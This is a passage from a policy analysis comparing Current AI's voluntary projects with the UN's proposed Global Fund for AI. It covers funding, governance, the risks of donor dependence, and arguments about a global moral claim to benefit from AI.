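Current AI mostly contributes to the first stage of the AI industry, the inputs, through resources such as Masakhane's language datasets and the African auditing tools, which other developers can use. It also offers some access to finished systems, since Alpha Chat is free and others may build their own versions of Suno Sutra. However, Alpha Chat does not run on a leading model, and Current AI has announced no agreement that would give any country access to one.

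Current AI does not share AI profits in the sense Dennis and colleagues meant. Google and Salesforce are among its backers, so some corporate money may reach grantees, but nothing suggests that the amount depends on how well the companies do. A company that had promised 1% of its AI profits would owe ten times as much if those profits grew tenfold, while a company that had made a fixed gift would owe nothing more.

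*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) argues that benefit sharing should redistribute economic gains, transfer technology and skills, and include measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Current AI contributes mainly to the transfer of technology.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The UN has proposed a fund with the more specific purpose of giving the countries with the least AI capacity a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models. Each country would also need a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. The UN sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", and the fund would help a group of countries move up from the bottom tier over two to four years. It would close once it had met its goals.

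The UN report uses the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria (the "health fund" below) as a precedent.

| | Current AI | Proposed Global Fund for AI | Health fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fund and build public-interest AI | Give every country a minimum AI capacity | Fight three diseases |
| Size | About $400 million in commitments | $1 billion to $3 billion to start | More than $65 billion disbursed since 2002 |
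| Priority countries | No published ranking by need | Those with the least AI capacity | Works in over 100 countries |
| Sources of money | Governments, foundations and companies, all voluntary | Mainly governments and foundations, all voluntary | Mainly governments, all voluntary |
| Beneficiaries' role in decisions | No published voting rights | Representatives on the steering committee | Recipient governments and affected communities on the board |
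| Public reporting | Announcements of grants and products | Yearly report on results; public record of contributions and decisions | Progress against targets; independent inspector general |

The two AI funds would help different places. The UN expects its fund to start mostly with least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states, a group of 92 countries. None of Current AI's nine country partners is in that group, nor are Lebanon and Brazil, where some of its first grantees work. Masakhane's datasets may still help people in much poorer countries, because many African languages are spoken in more than one country.

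Neither fund would be large for the job. If all 92 countries shared the UN's money equally, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. Current AI's commitments, divided the same way, would give each country about $4 million. The UN plans to start with only some of the 92, which would allow larger grants but make the others wait.

The UN would make grants the way the health fund does. A national committee that includes people from outside government prepares a plan, and independent experts review it. The fund then pays in stages as the country meets agreed targets. The first payment of an AI grant might cover training a country's first engineers and renting computing power, and the country would then have to show that public agencies were using both before it got the next payment.

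This arrangement gives governments far more responsibility than Current AI's grants do. That helps with building a national computing centre, which a small charity could not run. It is less suitable for a group like Portal sem Porteiras, whose Indigenous partners in the Amazon may want to keep their data from the government as well as from Google. Current AI can fund such a group without asking a ministry to include it in a national plan.

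The UN proposal is clearly better on decision-making than what Current AI has published. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that it isn't enough to invite poorer countries to the sidelines or ask them to sign agreements others have already drafted. Seats on a steering committee would meet part of that demand, depending on how many poorer countries held and whether donors could outvote them.

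Even at the health fund, money affects who has a say. The Global Fund (2025) announced that South Korea's latest pledge qualified it to join a voting group on its board. Velasco and colleagues recommend that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes in an AI fund. France promised about a quarter of Current AI's money, so it would exceed that limit if votes were proportional to contributions.

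Velasco and colleagues also describe two ways global funds have gone wrong. Companies can gain too much influence, as when drug-industry seats on Gavi's board helped keep prices secret. Funds can also depend on too few donors. Fifty donors supplied 92% of the money in one of the health fund's fundraising rounds, and in Liberia the donors' measures of success displaced local health targets. Current AI is exposed to both problems because it has seven core partners, two of them technology companies. However, this evidence comes from health and climate funds, and the white paper notes that nobody has systematically studied which ways of financing AI work in low-income countries.

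The Global Fund for AI has a better design on paper than Current AI, but unlike Current AI, it appears to have still been only a proposal in early December 2026. Governments asked for the UN's financing options in September 2024. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). That July he was still promising to present recommendations "soon" (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) noted in November that Guterres was stepping down after a decade, so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

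The UN has moved faster on help that does not require a large fund. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) describes the founding in Geneva, on 5 July 2026, of a UN-backed network of AI centres with members from 19 countries and organisations. The network plans to develop shared courses and widen access to open computing and data. In October, Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026) reported that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were starting their own AI initiative in five countries.

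These efforts could complement Current AI, because a country that gains computing power and trained staff through the UN could use an open dataset. But the UN warns that the growing number of funds may duplicate work and produce many pilot projects that nobody expands. Suno Sutra could become one of those projects unless a government or company pays to manufacture and distribute it.

### Five challenges for benefit sharing

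Dennis and colleagues identify five problems that could affect any attempt to share AI's benefits. Current AI avoids several of them, largely because its projects are modest.

Some of Current AI's work may be redundant, because markets may spread AI without help. Alpha Chat is the easiest project to call redundant, since several commercial chatbots were already available in most countries by January 2025. The language datasets are easier to defend. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises work by a UN scientific panel in November 2026, reports substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. Companies will probably close those gaps first where they expect customers, so Current AI can add most by funding work on languages whose speakers are few or poor. The panel also found that specialised tools in health and agriculture had already brought documented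 benefits, which supports Tisné's original preference for small models.

Sharing AI's benefits between countries could be intractable if governments and companies have too little reason to cooperate. Current AI avoided this problem by asking little of its backers. Google can help pay for an African speech dataset without giving up its best models, and France can contribute without first getting the US and China to agree. Demands for a share of profits or large amounts of computing power would meet much more resistance. Current AI's success in attracting backers is therefore weak evidence that the same coalition would support more ambitious sharing.

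**Added risk.** Wider access to AI can give more people dangerous capabilities. Recordings of everyday speech, tools for auditing hiring systems and chatbots well behind the leading models add little to that danger. Some of Current AI's work may make AI safer. UNIN notes that users can more easily bypass safety protections in some languages with little training data, and that test sets developed with native speakers help countries assess how systems perform. The risk would grow if Current AI released an open model as capable as the best commercial ones, because nobody could withdraw it after release.

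Leading states may refuse to share what they consider strategically valuable. US export controls on advanced chips already limit who can buy them. Researchers in Nairobi could still record Kenyan languages under such controls, but they might be limited in what they can train with the recordings. Current AI also competes for attention with states that have their own aims. Semafor's *UAE pledges $1B in AI investment into Africa* (2025) describes a plan by the UAE to spend two and a half times Current AI's total commitments on Africa alone. France's talk of a "third bloc" suggests that it, too, has strategic reasons for giving.

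A powerful country could coerce a recipient by threatening to withdraw help unless it changed its policies. Open datasets give donors little power to do this, since a country that has downloaded one can keep using it. Grants and hosted services give donors more power because they can be cut off. For example, Current AI's backers could stop paying for Alpha Chat's computing power, and a government that had built a public service on it would have to find a replacement.

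Poorer countries can also lose out even when no one threatens them. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to medical research, where countries have supplied genetic resources to foreign scientists and usually not received a fair return, such as access to pandemic-related products. The same could happen to people who record their speech for open datasets. Velasco and colleagues suggest requiring users of national data to contribute something back or document the local benefits. This would address the problem, but the dataset would no longer be fully open.

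### Voluntary giving and the claim to benefit

The main objection to using Current AI as a model is that its help is a gift. If its donors lose interest, a country that expected more datasets or a better chatbot has no right to demand them. The donors also decide whether to give more, even if AI makes their companies or economies much richer.

Donor funding can fall even for a large, well-established institution. The Global Fund, which finances health programmes, raised $11.34 billion towards a target of $18 billion at its pledging conference in November 2025, according to IDPC's *World leaders pledge $11 billion to fight AIDS, malaria and TB* (2025). It had announced more than $14.25 billion at the equivalent event three years earlier (Global Fund, 2022). African countries that receive its grants pledged $51.59 million in 2025, less than 0.5% of the total, so they could not have made up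 the difference.

The Global Fund for AI would have the same weakness, because all the contributions the UN proposes are voluntary. For example, it suggests that technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower one. The UN cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments imposed that charge on passengers, whereas a technology company could leave the UN scheme at any time.

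In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) set a standard that no voluntary fund of Current AI's size could meet. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. The claim covers technologies that could both transform many areas of life and do enormous good, and they expect advanced AI to qualify. Their arguments appeal to human rights, the unfairness of letting birthplace decide people's prospects, and the debt inventors owe to others whose knowledge they build on, among other grounds.

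An open dataset gives people an opportunity to benefit, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider the opportunity insufficient without material benefit. Suppose Masakhane publishes recordings in a language spoken by a farmer in rural Nigeria. The farmer gains only if someone uses them to build a helpful service that the farmer can afford to access. About two billion people have no internet access, and the Suno Sutra, which works offline, is still a prototype.

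It would be unfair to expect one foundation to satisfy humanity's claim to benefit from AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use this claim to judge whole systems for distributing technology, and they expect a mixture of open publication, free access, state services and international action. They also distinguish this claim from a right to help govern the technology. A fund could give every country a vote without delivering anything useful, or deliver a great deal while its donors made all the decisions.

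One of their examples supports voluntary giving. In 1959 a Volvo engineer, Nils Bohlin, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties, though they had no legal right to it. By their estimate, the belt has since saved between 250,000 and 350,000 lives in the United States alone. The gift worked because Volvo gave away something complete that other companies could cheaply copy. A finished speech dataset is similar, although someone has to keep adding to it as language changes. A chatbot is much less like a seat belt, because someone must keep paying to run it.

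Supporters of Current AI can therefore reply that a useful gift now is better than an entitlement that may never arrive. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting low-risk projects, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, immediately while governments discuss more ambitious plans. Current AI needed neither a treaty nor permission from the United States or China. It took sixteen months to make its first grants, but the UN has spent longer on its fund without making any.

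The international discussion also seems unlikely to end soon. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues had suggested as a forum for benefit sharing, met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder.

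This reply justifies starting with voluntary projects, but not relying on them indefinitely. A donor government might use a small gift to Current AI as an excuse to resist a larger obligation, although there is no evidence that any has.

Gavi offers a way to make gifts more dependable. Donor countries choose whether to join, but those that do sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by these pledges, so Gavi gets the money straight away and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The United Nations suggests similar bonds for AI. Current AI may be too small to justify the cost of issuing bonds, but France and the other core partners could still sign binding multi-year contracts and publish the payment dates. Grantees and partner countries would then know how much money was coming and when, but they would still have no claim to a share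 of AI's profits.
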